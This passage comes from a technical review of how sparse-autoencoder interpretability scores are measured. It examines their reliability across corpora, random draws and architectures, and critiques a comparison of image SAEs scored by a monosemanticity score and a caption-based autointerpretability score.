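| Correlation between corpora | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Agreement between the corpora is almost equally low in both cases. In the first, more draws would show that the features score much the same on both corpora. In the second, more draws would not help, because most of the lasting differences between features hold on only one corpus.

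For detection on Pythia, the published ICCs give a ratio of 0.151 / 0.178 = 0.85, which suggests noise. But on Apertus the ratio is 0.414 / 0.071 = 5.8, and a true ratio can't exceed 1. The two experiments differ too much for this calculation. The corpus experiment used the ten strongest texts for each feature, while the draw experiment sampled from the strongest 100. On Pythia, the mean simulation score for the Pile was 0.705 in the corpus experiment and at most 0.522 in the draw experiment. On Apertus, detection scores varied about three times as much between features in the corpus experiment as in the draw experiment.

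A valid comparison would use the same selection rule throughout. Researchers who score the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly could take several separate samples of 10,000 sequences from each corpus and find the top ten in each sample.

Averaging several draws also makes the scores more reliable. If single draws have a consistency ICC of r, the number of draws needed for an average with reliability T is

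T(1 − r) / ((1 − T)r)

With r = 0.178, five draws are enough for a reliability of 0.5, and 14 are enough for 0.75. With r = 0.12, the corrected value for simulation on Pythia, reaching the same reliabilities takes eight and 22 draws. Van der Ben and colleagues needed about 6,000 language model calls and six hours for five draws on Pythia, so doing the same in all four corpora would take about a day.

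### Comparing corpus, draw and architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also use variance decomposition to compare the effects of data and language model with the effect of SAE architecture. They scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard SAEs for each language model. The table shows the decomposition for Pythia.

| Source of variance | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
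| Corpus | 38% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| Draw | 50% | 20% | 11% | 63% |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 8% | 29% | 7% |
| Architecture | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The simulation figures given earlier, 59% and less than 7%, come from the paper's text, which differs somewhat from its full results. On Apertus, architecture accounts for 15% of the variance in detection scores, more than the explainer (9%) or paraphrasing (13%) but much less than the corpus (46%). The study concludes from these results that the other four choices together account for more variance than architecture in every score on both models.

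The percentages add up to about 100 without including stable differences between features, so they show how the five sources compare with one another, not how much of the total variance each explains.

The comparison also treats architecture differently from the other sources. A feature in one SAE has no fixed counterpart in another, so architecture can affect only the distribution of scores, while the corpus can also change each feature's score. The standard deviations of the mean scores on Pythia are a fairer way to compare the sources.

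| Conditions compared | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Four corpora | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| Five draws | 0.239 | 0.007 |
| Three architectures | 0.077 | 0.012 |

Architecture changes the average score about as much as the corpus does. The corpus accounts for 60% of the variance in detection scores and architecture for 1% because the corpus share evidently includes changes in individual features' scores, which largely cancel out in an average. The study's conclusion therefore holds most clearly for choosing features. Differences between the samples drawn are a serious problem when ranking SAEs by their average simulation score, but not when ranking them by their average detection score.

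The architecture with the highest average score depends on the metric. The standard SAE has the highest mean simulation score on Pythia (0.756, compared with 0.602 for Matryoshka), while Matryoshka has the highest mean detection score (0.678, compared with 0.658). The effects were similarly small in Chanin's comparison of Matryoshka variants, where the variant accounted for less than 10% of the variance in 15 of 34 metrics, and the training seed and the point in training accounted for the rest.

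### Five base models on one dataset

For images, the choice of base model can affect an SAE's scores more than the SAE's own settings do. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) trained 60 SAEs on five vision models of the same size, which had been trained in four different ways. It used the same ImageNet-1K images throughout and scored every SAE on seven metrics. The base model explained over 90% of the variance on three metrics and over 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only metric on which the SAE's settings mattered most.

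The clearest difference was in where features are active within an image. The active positions had strong spatial structure in SAEs on four of the models, but no more than chance in all the tested SAEs on the fifth, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

Gohil and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, so their decomposition can't measure its effect. We can't conclude from it that the dataset matters less than the base model, or that the base models would rank the same way on bird photographs. To find out, researchers would have to score the same SAEs on several datasets and add terms for the dataset and its interaction with the base model. The study also included only five base models, so the percentages could change considerably with a different five.

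If the base model accounts for a large share of the variation in monosemanticity scores, that may partly reflect the reference encoder, which is the model used to compute similarities. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of about 0.97 for features of the video model VideoMAE and 0.32 to 0.37 for features of DINOv2 when each model supplied its own similarities. The gap wasn't stable when CLIP supplied the similarities for both.

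### How strict the pass marks are

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting a score. The check repeats the scoring while changing one factor, by default the draw, and passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the Jaccard lift is at least 2. They describe passing as a minimum condition for reliable comparison, not a guarantee of validity.

A lift of 2 is easy to reach. With 250 features and top-ten lists, the overlap expected by chance is 10/490, or about 0.02. One shared feature gives an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053, for a lift of 2.6. The last column shows how often random scores would produce at least the given number of shared features.

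| Shared features out of ten | Overlap | Lift | Probability with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.176 | 8.6 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.333 | 16.3 | below 0.01% |

A score with no information about the features would pass the lift test about a third of the time on a single pair of datasets. Averaging the lift over the six pairs from four datasets reduces that rate to about 9%.

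A real score can also pass both tests when almost all of the top ten features change. For detection on Pythia, the two explainers gave an ICC of 0.747 and a lift of 2.56, which for one pair of lists means only one shared feature out of ten. The ICC can still be high because it is calculated over all the features, while the lift depends on small differences among the top-scoring ones.

The result can also depend on k. Across corpora, detection on Pythia has a lift of 4.34 for the top ten, which passes, and 1.60 for the top 20, which fails. The maximum possible lift changes too, from 49 for the top ten of 250 features to 24 for the top 20, so lifts for different values of k are not comparable. Reporting the number of shared features next to the lift and choosing k before seeing the scores makes the result clearer.

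The comparison also needs a rule for breaking ties. All the detection scores in the study's printed examples are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65, so many features are likely to tie for the last places in a top ten. Breaking ties by feature number would put the same features on both lists and inflate the lift. Random tie-breaking, averaged over many repeats, avoids this.

The ICC threshold follows a guideline by Koo and Li for clinical measurements. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises the guideline as rating values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. With a correlation of 0.5 between datasets, a third of feature pairs swap order, compared with 23% at 0.75 and 14% at 0.9. An ICC of 0.5 may be enough for a rough survey of many features, but steering a model with ten chosen features requires a higher value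 and a direct check that those ten keep their scores.

A confidence interval shows whether the data support a pass. Simulation on Pythia passes across explainers with an ICC of 0.568, but the interval runs from 0.362 to 0.728. Simulation would fail here if the lower end of the interval had to reach 0.5.

Resampling the features is one way to calculate such an interval. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for a different statistic. It draws 640 features with replacement from the original 640, keeps all of a feature's results together, and repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting values form the interval. Since the SAEs stay the same, the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of features. An interval calculated this way for an ICC across corpora would not show how a fifth corpus would compare with the first four.

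Resampling features with replacement works less well for top-k lists, because it puts copies of the same feature on a list. A permutation test is simpler. It shuffles the feature labels on one dataset, recalculates the lift, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled lifts are at least as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Features that never activate on one dataset

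All these statistics need a score for each feature on both datasets. Of the 258 Pythia features active on the Pile, 190 were active on all four corpora, and van der Ben and colleagues compared the corpora using those 190. Requiring ten activating texts in every corpus would have left 121.

The reported ICC of 0.151 applies only to features that activate on every dataset. The excluded features are more likely to be domain-specific, so the remaining features can look more general than the SAE as a whole.

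Features that activate on only one dataset also distort comparisons of mean scores. Suppose 80 features activate on both the animals and the catalogue, with a mean score of 0.70 on each, and 20 more activate only on the animals, with a mean of 0.50. The overall mean is then 0.66 on the animals and 0.70 on the catalogue, even though the shared features have the same mean on both.

The comparison of architectures on Apertus may have a similar problem. In the corpus experiment, the BatchTopK SAE had a mean detection score of 0.694 on the Pile, with a standard deviation of 0.146. In the explainer experiment, with the same SAE, corpus and explainer, the mean was 0.617 and the standard deviation 0.052. Random sampling of about 250 features can't explain a gap this large. The experiments may have included different kinds of features. For instance, the first may have included more features with fewer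 than ten activating texts. In the architecture experiment, the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.700 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.619, with standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.055. This gap is almost the same size, so it could come from which features were included rather than from the architecture.

A report should state each dataset's coverage, meaning the share of sampled features that can be scored on it. Wikipedia's coverage was 215 of the 258 features active on the Pile, or 83%. The report should also give mean scores for the shared features and for all scorable features, and the number of top features on one dataset that have no score on the other. If three of the top ten features on one dataset never activate on the other, the two top-ten lists can share at most seven features, even if every other score stays the same.

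Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that includes the corpus (name, size and domain), the number of activating examples and how researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist omits coverage. For comparisons between datasets, it should also include the form of the ICC, its confidence interval and the standard deviation of the scores.

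The list also needs the scoring model, which the study kept fixed. *C²R (2026)*, a paper on a training method for SAEs, suggests that the choice of scoring model can matter less than the draw. It scored the same SAEs with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. However, the two models are closely related, and a correlation would not reveal a shift in the average score.

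## A worked comparison on three image collections

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues published a comparison detailed enough for these checks. They trained three types of SAE on three image encoders and three image collections, then calculated a monosemanticity score (MS) and an autointerpretability score for each of the 27 SAEs. The three types rank in the same order by MS for every combination of encoder and collection, but the type with the lowest MS usually has the highest autointerpretability score.

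### Three types of SAE, three levels of sparsity

The collections are CUB (5,794 bird photographs), ImageNet100 (about 200 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes) and Caltech 101 (4,572 images of everyday objects). The encoders are DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, an early image transformer. These encoders split each image into small squares called patches, and the SAEs reconstruct the activations of single patches, not a summary of the whole image. Each SAE has 12,288 features, but the SAE types differ greatly in how many features they use at once.

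| SAE type | How it limits active features | Features active on a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | ReLU and an L1 penalty | About 6,150 (50%) |
| TopK | Keeps the largest entries of the code | About 2,440 (20%) |
| Matching pursuit | Picks one feature at a time, 100 times | 100 (0.8%) |

DINOv2 produces only 384 numbers per patch, so the Vanilla and TopK codes have more active features than DINOv2's output has numbers. Half of Vanilla's features are active, probably because batch normalisation centres each feature's values near zero before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The L1 penalty does little to lower that share because its weight λ is 10⁻⁵, at least 100 times smaller than the values the paper calls usual. Any difference between the three types could therefore come from their different levels of sparsity.

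### An autointerpretability score built on captions

Autointerpretability scores need text, so Chiaburu and colleagues turn each image into captions:

1. Divide every image into a grid of 4 × 4 cells. The captioning model LLaVA describes each cell, and the feature's activations are averaged over the patches in it.
2. Find the ten images with the highest average activation. The language model Gemma sees the captions and activations for five of them, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence description of the feature.
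3. Give Gemma this description and the captions of ten other images, made up of the remaining five top images and five random ones. Gemma predicts the activation of every cell.
4. Calculate the correlation between the 160 predictions and the true values.

This is the simulation score used for language models, with captioned grid cells in place of tokens. Because each cell has its own caption, the score can test where in an image a feature is active, which would not be possible with one caption per image.

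One feature from a Vanilla sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2 and CUB scored 0.76 with a description about green vegetation. Gemma predicted 8 or 9 for several cells whose true value was 5, but the score is a correlation, which such differences in scale don't affect.

An SAE's score is the average over 200 of its features, or 1.6% of the total. These have the highest mean activation among the features active on more than 320 cells. The MS doesn't require selecting features this way, and the paper doesn't describe any selection for its mean MS. The two averages may therefore cover different features, which could explain some of their disagreement.

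The captions also lose visual detail. The most frequent words in Gemma's descriptions are generic, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may result from the captions or the language model instead of the feature. The language model can matter as much as the SAE. For the same Vanilla SAE, the mean score was 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma 4 and 0.35 with a version six times larger.

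As a control, they shuffled the captions among the cells for this SAE. The mean score fell from 0.354 to −0.014, so the score depends on a real link between the captions and the activations. However, shuffling captions leaves the SAE unchanged, so it can't show whether training the SAE helped. DINOv2's raw activations are a more informative baseline for that. On CUB, they scored 0.276 in the final layer, compared with 0.349 for the SAE. Neither control covers ImageNet100 or Caltech 101.

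### A test with 16 people

Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people to check the score against human judgement, and kept the answers of the 16 who gave usable descriptions. Participants saw two features of the matching-pursuit SAE trained on DINOv2 and CUB, one active on branches and the other on water. They described each feature from five images, then rated every cell of ten more images as low, medium or high. The task took 25 minutes on average.

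The researchers then scored how well people and Gemma had predicted the activations on each image. They excluded six of the 20 images because the features were inactive on them. Across the other 14, people's scores and Gemma's correlated at r = 0.62, but the 95% interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to strong.

All 14 data points come from two features, and water was easier than branches for both people (0.63 against 0.51) and Gemma (0.88 against 0.66). This difference could produce part of the correlation even if people and Gemma did poorly on different images of the same feature. Two features are also too few to show whether people find higher-scoring features clearer. Both features come from one SAE, so the test can't show whether people would rank the three SAE types in the same order as the score.

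### The two rankings

The table gives the published means, with autointerpretability abbreviated to "AI score" and matching pursuit to "MP". Chiaburu and colleagues do not report the rankings, gaps and ratios discussed below, which are calculated from their published figures.

| Encoder and collection | AI score: Vanilla | AI score: TopK | AI score: MP | MS: Vanilla | MS: TopK | MS: MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
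| DINOv2, CUB | 0.349 | 0.162 | 0.348 | 0.0500 | 0.0221 | 0.0090 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet100 | 0.280 | 0.082 | 0.433 | 0.0059 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |
| DINOv2, Caltech 101 | 0.205 | 0.064 | 0.376 | 0.0124 | 0.0051 | 0.0021 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.282 | 0.1060 | 0.0580 | 0.0152 |
| ViT, ImageNet100 | 0.211 | 0.051 | 0.422 | 0.0808 | 0.0489 | 0.0101 |
| ViT, Caltech 101 | 0.151 | 0.048 | 0.383 | 0.0825 | 0.0450 | 0.0106 |
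| SigLIP, CUB | 0.352 | 0.146 | 0.275 | 0.0146 | 0.0089 | 0.0028 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet100 | 0.355 | 0.059 | 0.321 | 0.0033 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| SigLIP, Caltech 101 | 0.252 | 0.078 | 0.276 | 0.0068 | 0.0046 | 0.0011 |

TopK ranks last on autointerpretability in all nine rows, while matching pursuit ranks first in six and Vanilla in three. Vanilla ranks first on MS in all nine rows, followed by TopK and then matching pursuit.

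The ranking of the collections also depends on the score. CUB has the highest MS for every combination of encoder and SAE type, but with matching-pursuit SAEs it has the lowest autointerpretability score for every encoder.

Some of the gaps in autointerpretability are too small to interpret. With 160 cells, a feature's correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.155. For the Vanilla SAE on DINOv2 and CUB, 80.5% of features had a significant correlation and the mean was 0.349, which fits a standard deviation of about 0.23 between features. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for every SAE, the difference between two means of 200 features has a standard error of

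0.25 × √(2/200) = 0.025

A gap therefore needs to be about 0.05 to be distinguishable from the noise due to the choice of features. TopK trails the next type by at least 0.10 in every row, so it is clearly last. Vanilla's lead of 0.002 for DINOv2 on CUB is a tie, and the leader is also uncertain for SigLIP on ImageNet100 and Caltech 101.

Another problem with SigLIP is that many matching-pursuit features have no score. The correlation is undefined when the predicted and true activations are all zero, and the published means leave these features out. They make up 36 of the 200 matching-pursuit features on CUB, 12 on ImageNet100 and 33 on Caltech 101. No Vanilla features were affected. Gemma correctly predicted no activity in these cases, so a score of 0 seems harsh and a score of 1 generous. The table shows how much this choice affects the results.

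| SigLIP SAE | Vanilla | MP, undefined = 0 | MP, as published | MP, undefined = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.352 | 0.226 | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| ImageNet100 | 0.355 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.362 |
| Caltech 101 | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.276 | 0.396 |

On each collection, Vanilla leads if the undefined scores count as 0, and matching pursuit leads if they count as 1. Only five of the nine rows therefore have a clear leader, which is matching pursuit in all five.

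### Why the MS may follow activation density

Appendix C of the study gives the formula for the MS. It divides by the number of image pairs, like the equation in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. For a large collection, the result is approximately

MS divided by pairs ≈ m² × MS divided by total weight

where m is the feature's mean activation after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. Features that are active more often tend to have a larger m, so this formula favours dense SAEs. The MS order is indeed the order of density in all nine rows, from Vanilla (50%) to TopK (20%) to matching pursuit (0.8%).

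A modest difference in m is enough to produce this order. Vanilla's MS is five to eight times that of matching pursuit. If the images that activate vanilla features were as similar to each other as those that activate matching pursuit features, an m 2.3 to 2.9 times larger would explain the whole gap.

The densities themselves differ far more, by a factor of about 60, but they count patches. The MS uses only the strongest patch in each image, which narrows the difference. If a feature is active on a random 0.8% of patches, an image with 196 patches has an 80% chance of containing at least one active patch. The study doesn't report m, so density is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Recalculating the MS by dividing by total weight would test this explanation.

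Two other results support this explanation. Pach and colleagues, who divided by total weight, varied the number of active features from 1 to 50 in one type of SAE and found that sparser SAEs scored higher overall, the opposite of the pattern here. They also found much higher scores for SAE features than for raw neurons, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues found slightly higher scores for raw activations on all four DINOv2 layers they tested. Raw activations are rarely at the bottom of their range, so they have a large m.

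Chiaburu and colleagues report no strong correlation (at least 0.6) between the MS and density. Pooling all 27 SAEs gives a correlation of only about 0.48, but it mixes two effects. The encoder and the image collection change the level of the MS, while density changes the order within each row. Comparing SAEs with the same encoder and dataset is therefore a better test of whether a score follows sparsity.

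The MS depends heavily on the image collection. For Vanilla SAEs on DINOv2, it is about 8.5 times as high on CUB as on ImageNet100. The ratio is also 8.5 for TopK and about 9 for matching pursuit, so the difference has little to do with the type of SAE. The likely cause is that CUB's bird photographs resemble one another more than ImageNet100's pictures of 100 varied classes do.

On ViT, the same change of collection raises the MS by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. The reference encoder may explain this, since it changes with the base model. The DINOv2 SAEs are scored with ViT, the ViT SAEs with SigLIP and the SigLIP SAEs with DINOv2. If SigLIP's embeddings are crowded together like CLIP's, that would explain why the ViT SAEs' scores are high and vary little between collections.

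### Consistency and validity

In measurement theory, a score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, applies this distinction to AI evaluation. It draws on a framework by Jacobs and Wallach that divides validity into several types. The two that matter most here are convergent validity, which means that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and predictive validity, which means that it predicts related outcomes.

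The MS order is the same across the three collections, but it doesn't match the order given by the autointerpretability score. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.5 in six of the nine rows and 0.5 in the other three. Consistency can't settle which score is better, because an error that affects every collection in the same way also makes a score more consistent. Counting active features would also give the order Vanilla, TopK, matching pursuit in all nine rows, but that count doesn't measure interpretability.

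Connectivity, another metric in the study, is the share of feature pairs that are active together on at least one image. It equals 1.0000 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it barely changes between collections. Chiaburu and colleagues read these high values as a first sign that the features are polysemantic. But if half of all features are active on any patch, two unrelated features will both be active on about a quarter of patches, so chance alone would produce Vanilla's value of 1.0000.

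The autointerpretability score isn't a ground truth for judging the MS either, because it covers few features and depends on captions. Its top-and-random test may also favour sparse features, which are often inactive on the random images. But sparsity alone doesn't explain its ranking, since TopK is sparser than Vanilla and scores lower. The disagreement shows that at least one of the scores measures interpretability poorly for these SAEs, but not which one.

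The same problem could affect *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which uses the MS as its main measure of interpretability to test two new penalties for TopK SAEs. Both penalties act directly on the values from which TopK selects the active features. If a penalty lowered a feature's mean activation, dividing by the number of pairs would lower the feature's MS even if the images were just as similar.

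### What the training setup leaves open

Appendix B describes the training settings but doesn't state outright that each collection had its own SAEs. The coherence values suggest that it did. Coherence is the highest similarity between any two decoder directions in an SAE, so it doesn't depend on the images used for scoring. For TopK on DINOv2, it is 0.875 on CUB, 0.951 on ImageNet100 and 0.746 on Caltech 101, so these must be three different SAEs. The values for matching pursuit differ as well.

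The training and evaluation data therefore changed together. Matching pursuit had a higher autointerpretability score on ImageNet100 than on CUB, which could mean that ImageNet100 is better training data or that its images are easier to describe.

Vanilla's coherence values are harder to explain. Across all three collections, they are 0.3146 on DINOv2 and 0.2111 on both ViT and SigLIP. Separate training runs, especially on different encoders, would almost never produce the same value to four decimal places. The value seems to depend only on the number of dimensions, which is 384 for DINOv2 and 768 for the other two. It is also close to what 12,288 random directions would give, about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.21 in 768.

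One explanation is that the Vanilla decoders kept their random starting directions. An SAE with thousands of active features could reconstruct the activations well even from random directions, so the high reconstruction scores don't rule this out. The Vanilla SAEs would then resemble the frozen-decoder control, and their fairly good autointerpretability scores would come from the encoder alone. Alternatively, the researchers may have calculated coherence on untrained copies. Comparing the decoders before and after training would show which explanation is right. Without that comparison, the Vanilla rows are weak evidence about ordinary SAEs.

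The study also describes no repeated training runs. Each of its 27 result rows gives one value without a standard deviation, and the only seed it mentions is the one for splitting the images. The margin of 0.05 calculated above covers only the choice of features and leaves out the training seed and the draw of test images, which changed mean simulation scores considerably in the text experiments by van der Ben and colleagues.

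### Matching claims to evidence

The same table can support some claims but not others, because claims about a single feature, a ranking, the level of a score and human understanding each need different evidence.

A description has to work on a second dataset before it can support a claim that a feature represents a concept. Here, Gemma wrote and tested every description on the same collection. The vegetation feature, for example, may respond to outdoor backgrounds in general. Among the examples given to Gemma, a cell showing blue sky and clouds had an activation of 6, as high as a cell showing a leaf and higher than one showing grass. The score of 0.76 doesn't rule out that broader meaning, because birds often appear in front of leaves and grass.

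Most people in the study described the two features as branches and water, but some suggested that the features responded to the bird's surroundings. Testing the descriptions "branches" and "surroundings" on Caltech 101, where objects have many other backgrounds, would help show which fits better. If "green vegetation" failed there, the description might be too narrow, or the feature might behave differently outside bird photographs.

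**Which SAE is better.** A ranking is reliable only if its order is stable and its margins are larger than the noise. TopK's last place by autointerpretability comes closest to this standard, since TopK ranks last in nine rows and the smallest margin is twice the estimated noise. This result applies only to TopK SAEs with 20% of their features active, from one training run each. Matching pursuit clearly ranks first in five rows, but whether it ranks first in the other four is unresolved.

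The MS order is just as stable, but the gaps between its scores probably reflect density. To draw conclusions about SAE types from either ranking, researchers would need to train all three types at the same sparsity, with several seeds, and score the same selection of features with both metrics. The published means can't support claims about individual features, because calculating an ICC or a Jaccard lift requires each feature's score on several datasets.

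Judging how interpretable an SAE is in absolute terms requires a calibrated scale that runs from the score of an uninformative feature to a meaningful maximum. The study's MS values of 0.0500 on CUB and 0.0059 on ImageNet100 lack such a scale because it reports no uniform level for either dataset. The study compares its MS range of 0.0004 to 0.106 with the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 that Pach and colleagues reported for image-level SAEs. However, Pach and colleagues divide by total weight, so much of this gap may come from the formula. With m = 0.1, a score of 0.5 under their formula becomes 0.005 under the study's.

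A random baseline is a good first comparison if it has the same settings as the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports MS values of 0.356 to 0.714 for SAEs on DINOv3, 0.036 to 0.394 for SAEs on the medical model BiomedParse, and 0.038 to 0.202 for a baseline with random weights. It concludes that the baseline falls well below both models. The ranges support this for DINOv3, but those for BiomedParse and the baseline overlap, so some BiomedParse SAEs may be no better than random. Comparing each SAE with its matching baseline would show which ones.

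The autointerpretability score has a better-defined zero, since shuffled captions scored close to zero on CUB. Even so, 0.35 isn't clearly better than the roughly 0.15 the study quotes for text, or worse than the 0.66 for proteins, because those results come from other inputs and other language models. Repeating the shuffled-caption control on all three collections would at least show whether zero means the same thing on each.

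Any claim about whether people understand the features needs tests with people on more than one dataset. The 16 participants saw only bird photographs, and the much larger study by Pach and colleagues used only ImageNet. That study also can't validate the MS values here. It tested a different formula, and people agreed with the score only slightly more often than chance when two features' scores differed by less than 0.1. Nearly every difference in this table is that small.

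A suitable test would use features from all three SAE types, including some on which the two scores disagree. One group of people would use CUB images to describe each feature, then predict its activations on new images from both CUB and Caltech 101. A second group would do the same, but with descriptions based on Caltech 101 images. The number of features matters more than the number of images per feature. If the true correlation between human and automated scores is 0.62, estimating it to within about 0.1 takes roughly 150 independent features, compared with the two in this study.
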